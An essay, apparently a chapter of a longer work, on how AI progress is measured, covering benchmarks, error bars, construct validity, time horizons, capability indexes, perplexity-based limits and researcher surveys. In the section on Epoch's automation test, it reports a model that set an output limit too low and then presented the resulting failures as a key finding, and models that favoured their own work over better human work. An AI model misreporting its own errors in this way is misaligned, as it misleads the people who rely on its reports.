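When DARPA returned to speech research in the 1980s, its managers needed an answer to this charge. From 1987 the agency ran most of its speech and language research as common tasks, and the government's measurement institute, now called NIST, prepared and scored the tests. In 1991 the DARPA manager Charles Wayne wrote in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* that two of these programmes emphasised "objective performance evaluation".

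Common tasks appealed to funders because an official can't easily tell whether a theory of grammar is any good, but can see whether the error rate has fallen since last year. A demonstration is weaker evidence, because the researcher picks the examples. Common tasks also ruled out the imaginary second versions of programs that Drew McDermott had complained about, because only a program that runs can get a score.

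Some researchers complained that the method was like being back in first grade, told what to do and tested over and over. But AI was short of money again after 1987, and a method that promised reliable results was attractive. It also worked, in that error rates tended to fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, before levelling off. Around the end of the 1980s DARPA extended the method to machine translation, a subject on which Pierce's committee had nearly ended research. By then a team at IBM was making progress with a system that learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French.

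The main shortage was now of data that people were free to share. The Linguistic Data Consortium began work in 1992 to fix this, as Cieri, Liberman and colleagues recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022). DARPA had adopted common tasks to make its programmes more rigorous, but the shared data and scores also helped newcomers join in and researchers understand each other's results.

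The best-known common task came from computer vision. From 2010 the ImageNet challenge gave teams about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested their systems on other photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. Each system had five guesses per photograph. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto got all five wrong on about 15 percent of the test photographs, compared with about 26 percent for the best rival system. Researchers who had given up on neural networks could see that this one had won without a theory of why it worked, and within a few years most of computer vision had switched to deep learning. Dotan and Milli note in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) that people commonly cite this result as a cause of deep learning's rise.

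### How scores became a norm of publication

Once everybody was reporting scores on the same few datasets, reviewers began to expect those scores. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) wrote that a record score on a popular dataset helped get a paper accepted. Researchers who tested their systems on less familiar real-world data found the results harder to publish.

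*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined what researchers say in favour of their own work. It covered the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every property presented as desirable. They started with a list of ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, tested it on ten papers, and added new values as they found them. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

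| What authors presented as desirable | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to other data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Researchers usually claimed good performance by showing a better score than earlier work on some dataset. They also explained their projects mainly by the needs of other researchers. In 68 percent of the papers they mentioned no societal need, and in 98 percent they mentioned no possible negative effect.

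Deciding which values a sentence expresses takes judgement. Pairs of researchers annotated 40 percent of the papers and agreed 87 percent of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, their score for the values in each paper was 0.45 out of 1, which is only moderate. Small differences in the table, such as 84 versus 88 percent, therefore mean little, but inconsistent annotation is unlikely to explain the gap between 96 percent and zero. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose famous papers, so their figures describe the work that the field rewards and may not hold for ordinary papers. The newest papers in the sample are from 2019, before most of the current argument about superintelligence.

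### A NeurIPS track for benchmarks

The field depended on datasets but gave people little credit for making them. At recent NeurIPS conferences, Vanschoren and Yeung counted fewer than five accepted papers a year that mainly proposed a new dataset, and only about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. NeurIPS opened a Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 and accepted 174 of the 484 papers submitted to it that year (Vanschoren and Yeung, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, 2021).

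Submissions to the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). By 2024 it was about as hard to get into as the main track, with an acceptance rate of 25.3 percent against 25.8 percent. It was still much smaller than the main track, which had 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

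NeurIPS found that 84 percent of the papers accepted to the track in 2025 introduced a new dataset. That year the organisers began requiring authors to put their data in a lasting public repository and describe it in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. But of the 155 reviewers who answered a survey afterwards, 11 percent had judged the work from the paper alone, without looking at the data.

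For 2026 the organisers renamed the track "Evaluations and Datasets" and widened its scope. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the choice of what to measure and how to interpret it often affects a paper's conclusions as much as the model's design does. Researchers may now submit a negative result, or a study of why an existing benchmark fails, without building a new model or beating an old one. Anyone submitting a dataset must state which claims it can support, under what assumptions and within what limits. A large dataset without this explanation will probably fall outside the track's scope.

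The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers also made anonymous submission the default, except for datasets that would reveal who made them. Authors must release their code if their main contribution is something like a benchmark suite or a software tool. Dataset authors must describe known biases, limits and sensitive information. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, reviewers of a benchmark paper assess whether it deals properly with overfitting, where developers tune systems to a particular test, and saturation, where the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Reviewers on this track may not use language models to help them.

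These rules partly correct the problem Birhane and colleagues found. A researcher can now publish at NeurIPS by showing that a well-known benchmark score means less than people thought. But papers still have to be about evaluation, so the rules help researchers much less if nobody knows how to evaluate the question they study.

### How much a one-point lead proves

Much of the progress on common tasks has come in small steps, and researchers in some fields have celebrated gains of 1 percent. On a small test, a gain of that size may be due to chance.

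*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool. A different draw would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary from draw to draw. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share correct and *n* is the number of questions. If a model gets 80 percent right on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 76.5 to 83.5 percent.

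Suppose a rival scores 81 percent, which is five more correct answers. Both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. The rival's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse to nearly 6 points better.

When both models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends looking at the difference between their scores on each question. Say both models get 375 questions right, the rival alone gets another 30, and the first model alone gets another 25. The standard error of the one-point lead then falls to about 1.5 points, because the questions that both models find easy or hard no longer add noise. The lead is still smaller than its standard error. With the same rate of disagreement, a one-point lead would need roughly 4,200 questions to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

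A benchmark score can be less precise than the number of questions suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several answers wrong. When Miller accounted for this with real models, the standard error was about three times as large as the simple formula gives.

He also complained of a "highest number is best" mentality, in which developers put the top score in bold type without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. The complaint is still fair. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, analysed one public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant. Some authors now have to address the problem in a checklist, such as the one attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), which has an item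 on error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for a paper's main claims.

None of this affects the 2012 ImageNet result, because the winner led by about 11 percentage points and the standard error of each score, measured on 100,000 photographs, was just over 0.1 points.

### What the method is good for, and what it leaves out

ImageNet is probably the best argument for common tasks. Researchers had disagreed about neural networks for decades, and reputations, funding and taste all influenced the debate. A hidden test let a small team quickly show that its unfashionable method worked. Its rivals could then study the method and try it on the same data. Common tests also expose hype, because a company that says its system understands speech has to explain why the system still gets one word in five wrong.

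When a field judges progress by benchmarks, people start working for the score. In 2006 Netflix began offering $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in predicting how customers would rate films. After three years two teams tied to four decimal places on the hidden test, and Netflix gave the prize to the one that had submitted twenty minutes earlier. It never put the winning algorithm into service. ImageNet's organisers limited teams to two submissions a week, because a team that tests many versions of a system gradually learns about the hidden answers. In 2015 the organisers found that a group at Baidu had opened extra accounts and submitted about 200 times.

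Success on a benchmark also affects which benchmarks researchers choose next. Dotan and Milli argue that as deep learning rose, researchers put more weight on tests where data and computing power were plentiful, the conditions that suit deep learning. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a similar loop, in which the high value researchers put on performance leads later work to prioritise it too. Deep learning went on to do well outside the tests that favoured it, so those tests were not the only reason it won. But researchers who follow benchmark scores can neglect approaches that need a different kind of test, and may take years to notice.

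Questions without a metric fare worst. For example, there is no labelled dataset for testing whether a society can keep control of machines more capable than its members. A researcher can study a measurable part of such a question, such as whether a model obeys an instruction to stop, but must then argue, without help from the common task method, that the result bears on the larger question.

### Claims that come without a test

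Someone trained in this tradition who hears that machines will soon surpass people is likely to ask on which test, and usually there isn't one. The phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" doesn't list the tasks, so nobody could score a system against it. The stricter standard that Genewein and colleagues propose would be even harder to apply, because someone would first have to assemble the experts to establish the score a machine had to beat.

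Researchers can measure bounded recursive self-improvement because it already depends on an outside check. Open-ended self-improvement is harder to measure, since an outside benchmark can record some of the results but may miss goals the system has newly adopted.

Asking for a test is still a good way to begin. It makes people say what they expect to see, and it has exposed a lot of empty claims since the 1960s. Researchers go wrong when they treat the lack of a test as evidence that nothing is coming. Oren Etzioni's school science prize was a common task, and it showed correctly how little programs could do in 2016. He also used it as evidence that progress would be slow, which the scores could not show, and his own institute's system soon proved him wrong. (Whether a higher score on such an exam says much about general ability is another matter.)

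The demand for a test should also apply to people who say superintelligence is far away. The AAAI Fellow who told Etzioni "Centuries most likely" had no benchmark for that estimate either.

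## Can benchmark scores show how close machines are to surpassing people?

Even a claim that comes with a test needs an argument that the test result supports it. A model that correctly answers 95 percent of a set of school maths problems can clearly do those problems. Concluding that it can reason mathematically requires a further argument, and concluding that it is close to surpassing people requires a much longer one.

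### Construct validity

Construct validity is how far a test measures the ability people take it to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers had to test traits, such as personality, that they could not observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into parts to show where it can go wrong. The makers of GSM8K, a popular test, wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. They had models answer primary-school maths word problems and counted the answers that exactly matched the right number. A model could fail because it wrote the right number in the wrong format, or succeed because it had seen the problem before, and in either case the score would not reflect its reasoning.

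Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, had already objected to researchers treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general AI. Their main examples were ImageNet and GLUE, a set of nine tests of language understanding. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Raji and colleagues argued that a dataset can't stand in for general ability any more than a museum can contain everything, because somebody always has to pick a limited set of examples. They wanted benchmarks to go back to testing specific, clearly described tasks. Most models in 2021 were narrow, so one could do well on GLUE and be useless at nearly everything else. That is much less true of 2026 models, but the argument about datasets doesn't depend on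 how good the models are.

Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, checked how well benchmark makers had dealt with the problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six large conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts reviewed these by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed list of questions about how the authors had defined the ability, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

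Almost every benchmark had a weakness. About a fifth of the papers did not define the ability being tested, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested, such as those of "harmlessness." Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only about half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16 percent included error estimates or statistical tests, which supports Miller's complaint about missing error bars.

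Many authors had also used questions that were easy to get, which can distort a score in ways they may not notice. AIME, an American school maths competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 out of 1, so a difference of a few points in any of these percentages means little. The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses the many tests that frontier labs run but never submit to a conference.

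### Saturation and contamination

Even a valid benchmark stops being useful once models score near the maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was for several years the usual measure of what a language model knew. According to Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9 percent when the test came out in 2020, compared with 25 percent for guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting their scores. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that scored much above 93 percent would probably have memorised the wrong answers.

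Benchmarks now saturate faster, even when they are much harder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, with problems that could take a professional mathematician weeks. The best model at the time scored about 5 percent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version that month, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Latent Space reported the same score, along with 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It also reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI was saying that AGI had arrived.

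The team behind the ARC puzzles was more cautious. According to MindStudio, it called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but said it did not prove general intelligence. OpenAI had also run Astra with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. People may well use it that way, but the older models on the company's chart were tested under less favourable conditions, so part of the gap may come from the set-up.

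A saturated benchmark is good evidence that models have improved, but it shows little about how much further they could go. A score of 97.6 percent doesn't show whether a model barely managed the problems or could easily have solved much harder ones.

Contamination is a different fault, in which a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. Language models learn from a large part of the public internet, so this can happen unintentionally. Bean and colleagues found that 38 percent of benchmarks reused material from human exams or older benchmarks, which makes contamination more likely.

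One way to check for contamination is to use a newer version of the same test. Epoch's researchers did this with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game released nearly ten years ago that players have discussed at length online. Astra won 98 percent of its games at the basic difficulty and 17 percent at the hardest, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. At the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026, it won 35 percent. That setting is easier than the original's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that had only memorised advice about the first game should have done badly at the second. The best human players win an estimated 85 percent of games at the original's hardest setting and 95 percent at the sequel's.

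### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

If abilities can appear without warning, today's scores are a poor guide to what next year's models can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, beyond which scores rose steeply.

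Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that these jumps might be a mirage caused by the choice of metric, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole number right about 0.1 percent of the time (0.5¹⁰). At 70 percent per digit it succeeds 3 percent of the time, at 90 percent it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Steady improvement on the digits therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a leap, which disappears if researchers score the same answers digit by digit.

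Smooth metrics can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) argues that on a multiple-choice question, a model may come to rate the right answer as more likely while also rating the wrong ones as more likely, so it gets no better at telling them apart. The paper also objects to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth. One model might ignore the question and always be certain that the answer is A, while another ignores it and always gives each of four options 25 percent. If the right answers are spread evenly, the first has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75. Lower is better, so the second looks like a big improvement, although neither can answer the questions. Even with smooth metrics, when Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted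 text instead of by size, some abilities stayed at the level of guessing until prediction had improved to a certain point.

Both sides have shown that the choice of metric can change the conclusion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing metric but rises smoothly on a finer one. The jump is real for somebody who needs all ten digits of an answer to be correct, but a forecaster who had tracked accuracy on individual digits could have predicted it. However, researchers have often identified which smooth measure to track only after the jump.

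### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, wanted a measure easier to relate to real work than a percentage. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person, from a few seconds to many hours. Then they had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

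METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve on which each halving of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. Suppose a model succeeds on 50 percent of 60-minute tasks and 77 percent of 15-minute tasks. Its odds are 1 to 1 on the longer tasks and 77 to 23, or about 3.35 to 1, on the shorter ones. Going from 60 minutes to 15 takes two halvings, so each multiplies the odds by √3.35, or about 1.83. Going from 60 minutes to four hours takes two doublings, so the odds fall to about 1 to 3.35, a success rate of 23 percent.

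Each halving of task length multiplies the model's odds of success by 1.83, so going from even odds to the 4-to-1 odds of an 80 percent success rate takes ln 4 / ln 1.83, or about 2.3, halvings. The model's time horizon is therefore 60 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but about 12 minutes at 80 percent. If the same relationship held for much shorter tasks, the 99 percent horizon would be about 18 seconds. The 50 percent horizon may be enough for someone who can check every result, but the 99 percent horizon is closer to what matters for unsupervised work.

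METR put the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at nearly five hours. In a passage that Ftrain reposted, Anthropic pointed out that this is how long the work would take a human, in an idealised setting where nobody interrupts and mistakes have no consequences. People often mistake it for the time the model spends working, but in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, 99.9 percent of the model's turns lasted about 42 minutes or less.

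METR's tasks also differ in more than length. Many of the short ones are simple, such as looking something up, whereas the long ones tend to need specialist knowledge. A model's longer horizon could reflect a better ability to sustain work, or just more knowledge of machine learning.

The time-horizon method gets harder to use as models improve. To measure a horizon of one month, researchers would have to time skilled people on many month-long projects, and new models would come out before they finished. A task that no human can complete has no length in human working time, so the method would stop working at about the point where superintelligence would begin.

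### One number for general ability

Epoch deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a single capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Ignoring lucky guesses, a model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 percent. Models 2, 4 and 6 units above the benchmark's difficulty are expected to score 88, 98 and 99.8 percent. Equal gains in capability therefore add less and less to the score as it nears 100 percent.

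The researchers then find the values that best fit all the published scores, which at first covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark by using other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. Epoch publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

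Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote that this was more than the trend since late 2024 predicted, but that it was only one data point. Epoch AI had already found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that METR's time horizons also started growing faster that year. Because the two measures agree, the acceleration is less likely to come from a quirk of one method, although both depend heavily on tasks that are easy to grade.

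Ho and colleagues proposed using the index to detect recursive self-improvement. If AI systems took over AI research and doubled the pace of progress, the scores should start rising faster. In simulated data, the researchers could detect this acceleration within two to three months. The warning would come after the acceleration had begun, but much sooner than one from economic statistics.

The model with the highest overall score may not lead in every skill. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when Astra first topped the index, it led on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The index also has no score that marks the level of an average adult, a leading scientist or a superintelligence, so a score of 174 shows that a model is well above GPT-5 but not how it compares with people.

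Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to provide a human reference point in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, visual processing and working memory, from a psychological theory of human intelligence and weighted them equally. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

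GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Adding up the scores for the ten abilities lets a high score in one make up for a low score in another. Multiplying them instead, on the theory that a mind without one ability can't do much with the rest, would give a total of zero. The test results can't show which method is right. With either method, the scale stops at 100 percent, the level of a well-educated adult, so no score on it could be evidence of superintelligence.

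### Trying to automate Epoch

In October 2026, Epoch published a test of whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's staff. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch checked the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

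Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65 percent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warned against concluding that AI could do two-thirds of the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements and failed the harder ones. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but presenting the resulting failures as a finding would worry a supervisor more.

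Epoch tested six models again in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly level at the top of its index. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. But two Claude models reached the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

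Two models with almost the same index score were thus 17 points apart on Epoch's work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put them in the opposite order, ranking GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. Each test probably measures how good a model is at the particular kinds of work the test's makers chose, because two tests of a general skill at professional work should agree more closely than this.

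Epoch's test is also small and covers one unusual employer. Hong and colleagues had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense in a test of what remains to be automated, but if researchers drop every task that the models master, the test will show no mastered tasks however much the models improve.

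Scores on other tests of paid work are also low, and at least one is rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an AI's work on a real freelance project as at least as good as a professional's. The best result rose from 2.5 percent when the index came out to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On AA-Briefcase, a test based on projects that last several weeks, the same model had the highest score but met every requirement on only 3 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder.

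An all-or-nothing score like that last one can change quickly, for the same reason the score for the ten-digit number can. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each one 84 percent of the time, it will meet all 20 on about 3 percent of tasks. At 97 percent per requirement, it will meet all 20 on more than half of tasks.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a measure of progress in a new way, to limit how capable AI may become. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity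 of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. They measure how well each model predicts computer code it has not trained on, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI's abilities come mainly from learning to predict, so developers could use perplexity as a shared measure. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but said he didn't know what they would be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

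*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure. Its advantages for this purpose include having no ceiling at human level and needing no examiner to write questions or mark answers. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

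Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index close to Epoch's.

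| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the index, although GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss and would be expected to be the most capable. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Mowshowitz likewise notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A company that tracked only its loss would have missed most of the progress over that period.

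Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can change the number without changing what a model can do. Davidmanheim says one reason companies' figures are hard to compare is that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 175, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.69, and the second is already in the range that worried Pachocki. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but a company could still lower its figure by choosing training data that resembled the test.

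The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push companies to work more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved on Epoch's index about half as fast as the leading downloadable models (35 to 75 percent, allowing for statistical uncertainty). If the same holds for the frontier labs, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

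Kaplan makes a strong case against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had also asked for other measurements. Kaplan wants to combine several, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much weight to give perplexity.

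Mowshowitz quotes a more basic objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Without such predictions, companies can agree on a limit but can't know whether a model will reach it before or after gaining the ability they are worried about.

### What a score is evidence for

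If a model does well on a fresh test under fair conditions, it can do that kind of task. A poor result is weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions, better tools or more computing time might have improved the score.

Superintelligence has to outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a high average score cannot establish it. A model's worst results matter more. The six models that Epoch tested in November 2026 could not plan an experiment to the standard of its ordinary staff, so they were not superintelligent. That conclusion applies only to those six, and OpenAI's loss figures include an internal model that predicts code better than GPT-6.2 does.

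Scores can also show that progress is speeding up, as the Epoch index and METR's time horizons both suggest. But nobody can use them to tell how close superintelligence is without knowing where it lies on the scale. Nobody knows what a model with 200 points could do, even though it is easy to extend the line on Epoch's chart that far. Today's low scores don't show that superintelligence is far away either, because scores can rise quickly, as they did on Etzioni's science exam and on FrontierMath.

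## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

Benchmarks can't show when superintelligence will arrive, so people who want a date often ask AI researchers. Etzioni's poll of 80 AAAI Fellows was early and small. Later surveys reached thousands of researchers, and two of their results seem to conflict. About half of AI researchers see at least a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless, but only 3 percent name this kind of risk as their main worry about AI.

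### The main surveys

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 549 people for their paper *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and 170 of them, or 31 percent, replied. They contacted the 100 most-cited authors in the field, members of the Greek AI society, and people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or meetings about AGI. The response rate was 65 percent among people from the AGI meetings and 10 percent among the Greek society's members, and people from the AGI meetings made up about two-fifths of all respondents. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that by 2040 machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among the 29 most-cited authors who replied, the median year for a 50 percent chance was 2050.

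AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, used the simpler rule of surveying people who had recently published at the top conferences. In 2016 it approached authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 answered. Allan Dafoe, who had criticized Etzioni for never asking about danger, was on the team. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with a random half of the authors from the same two conferences. For the 2023 round it added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and a journal, found about 18,500 working email addresses and offered each person $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the results of the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

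*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a University College London (UCL) group that studies science and society. The group invited 99,516 people who had posted papers in AI-related categories on a preprint site since 2020, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. It offered no payment and asked for opinions instead of forecasts. The response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the final analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited.

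| Survey | Year | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 (easier definition) |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| UCL | 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | not asked |

After the 2023 round, AI Impacts published a reanalysis in December 2024 and an explanation of its methods in October 2025. By January 2026, it had not published a newer round.

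### 2047 or 2116?

The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2047. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and there the 50 percent date was 2116. These dates don't fit together. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines do every task better and more cheaply, there is no occupation left in which people do better. Full automation should come at the same time as HLMI or earlier, yet respondents put it 69 years later. (Someone might reply that a job is more than its separate tasks, but holding the tasks together is presumably a task as well.)

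The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation has been more than sixty years in all three rounds, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* has no firm explanation for it. The two questions prepared respondents differently. Only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about full automation first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs. Respondents most often named "computer and mathematical" work, so many AI researchers expected jobs like their own to be among the last automated.
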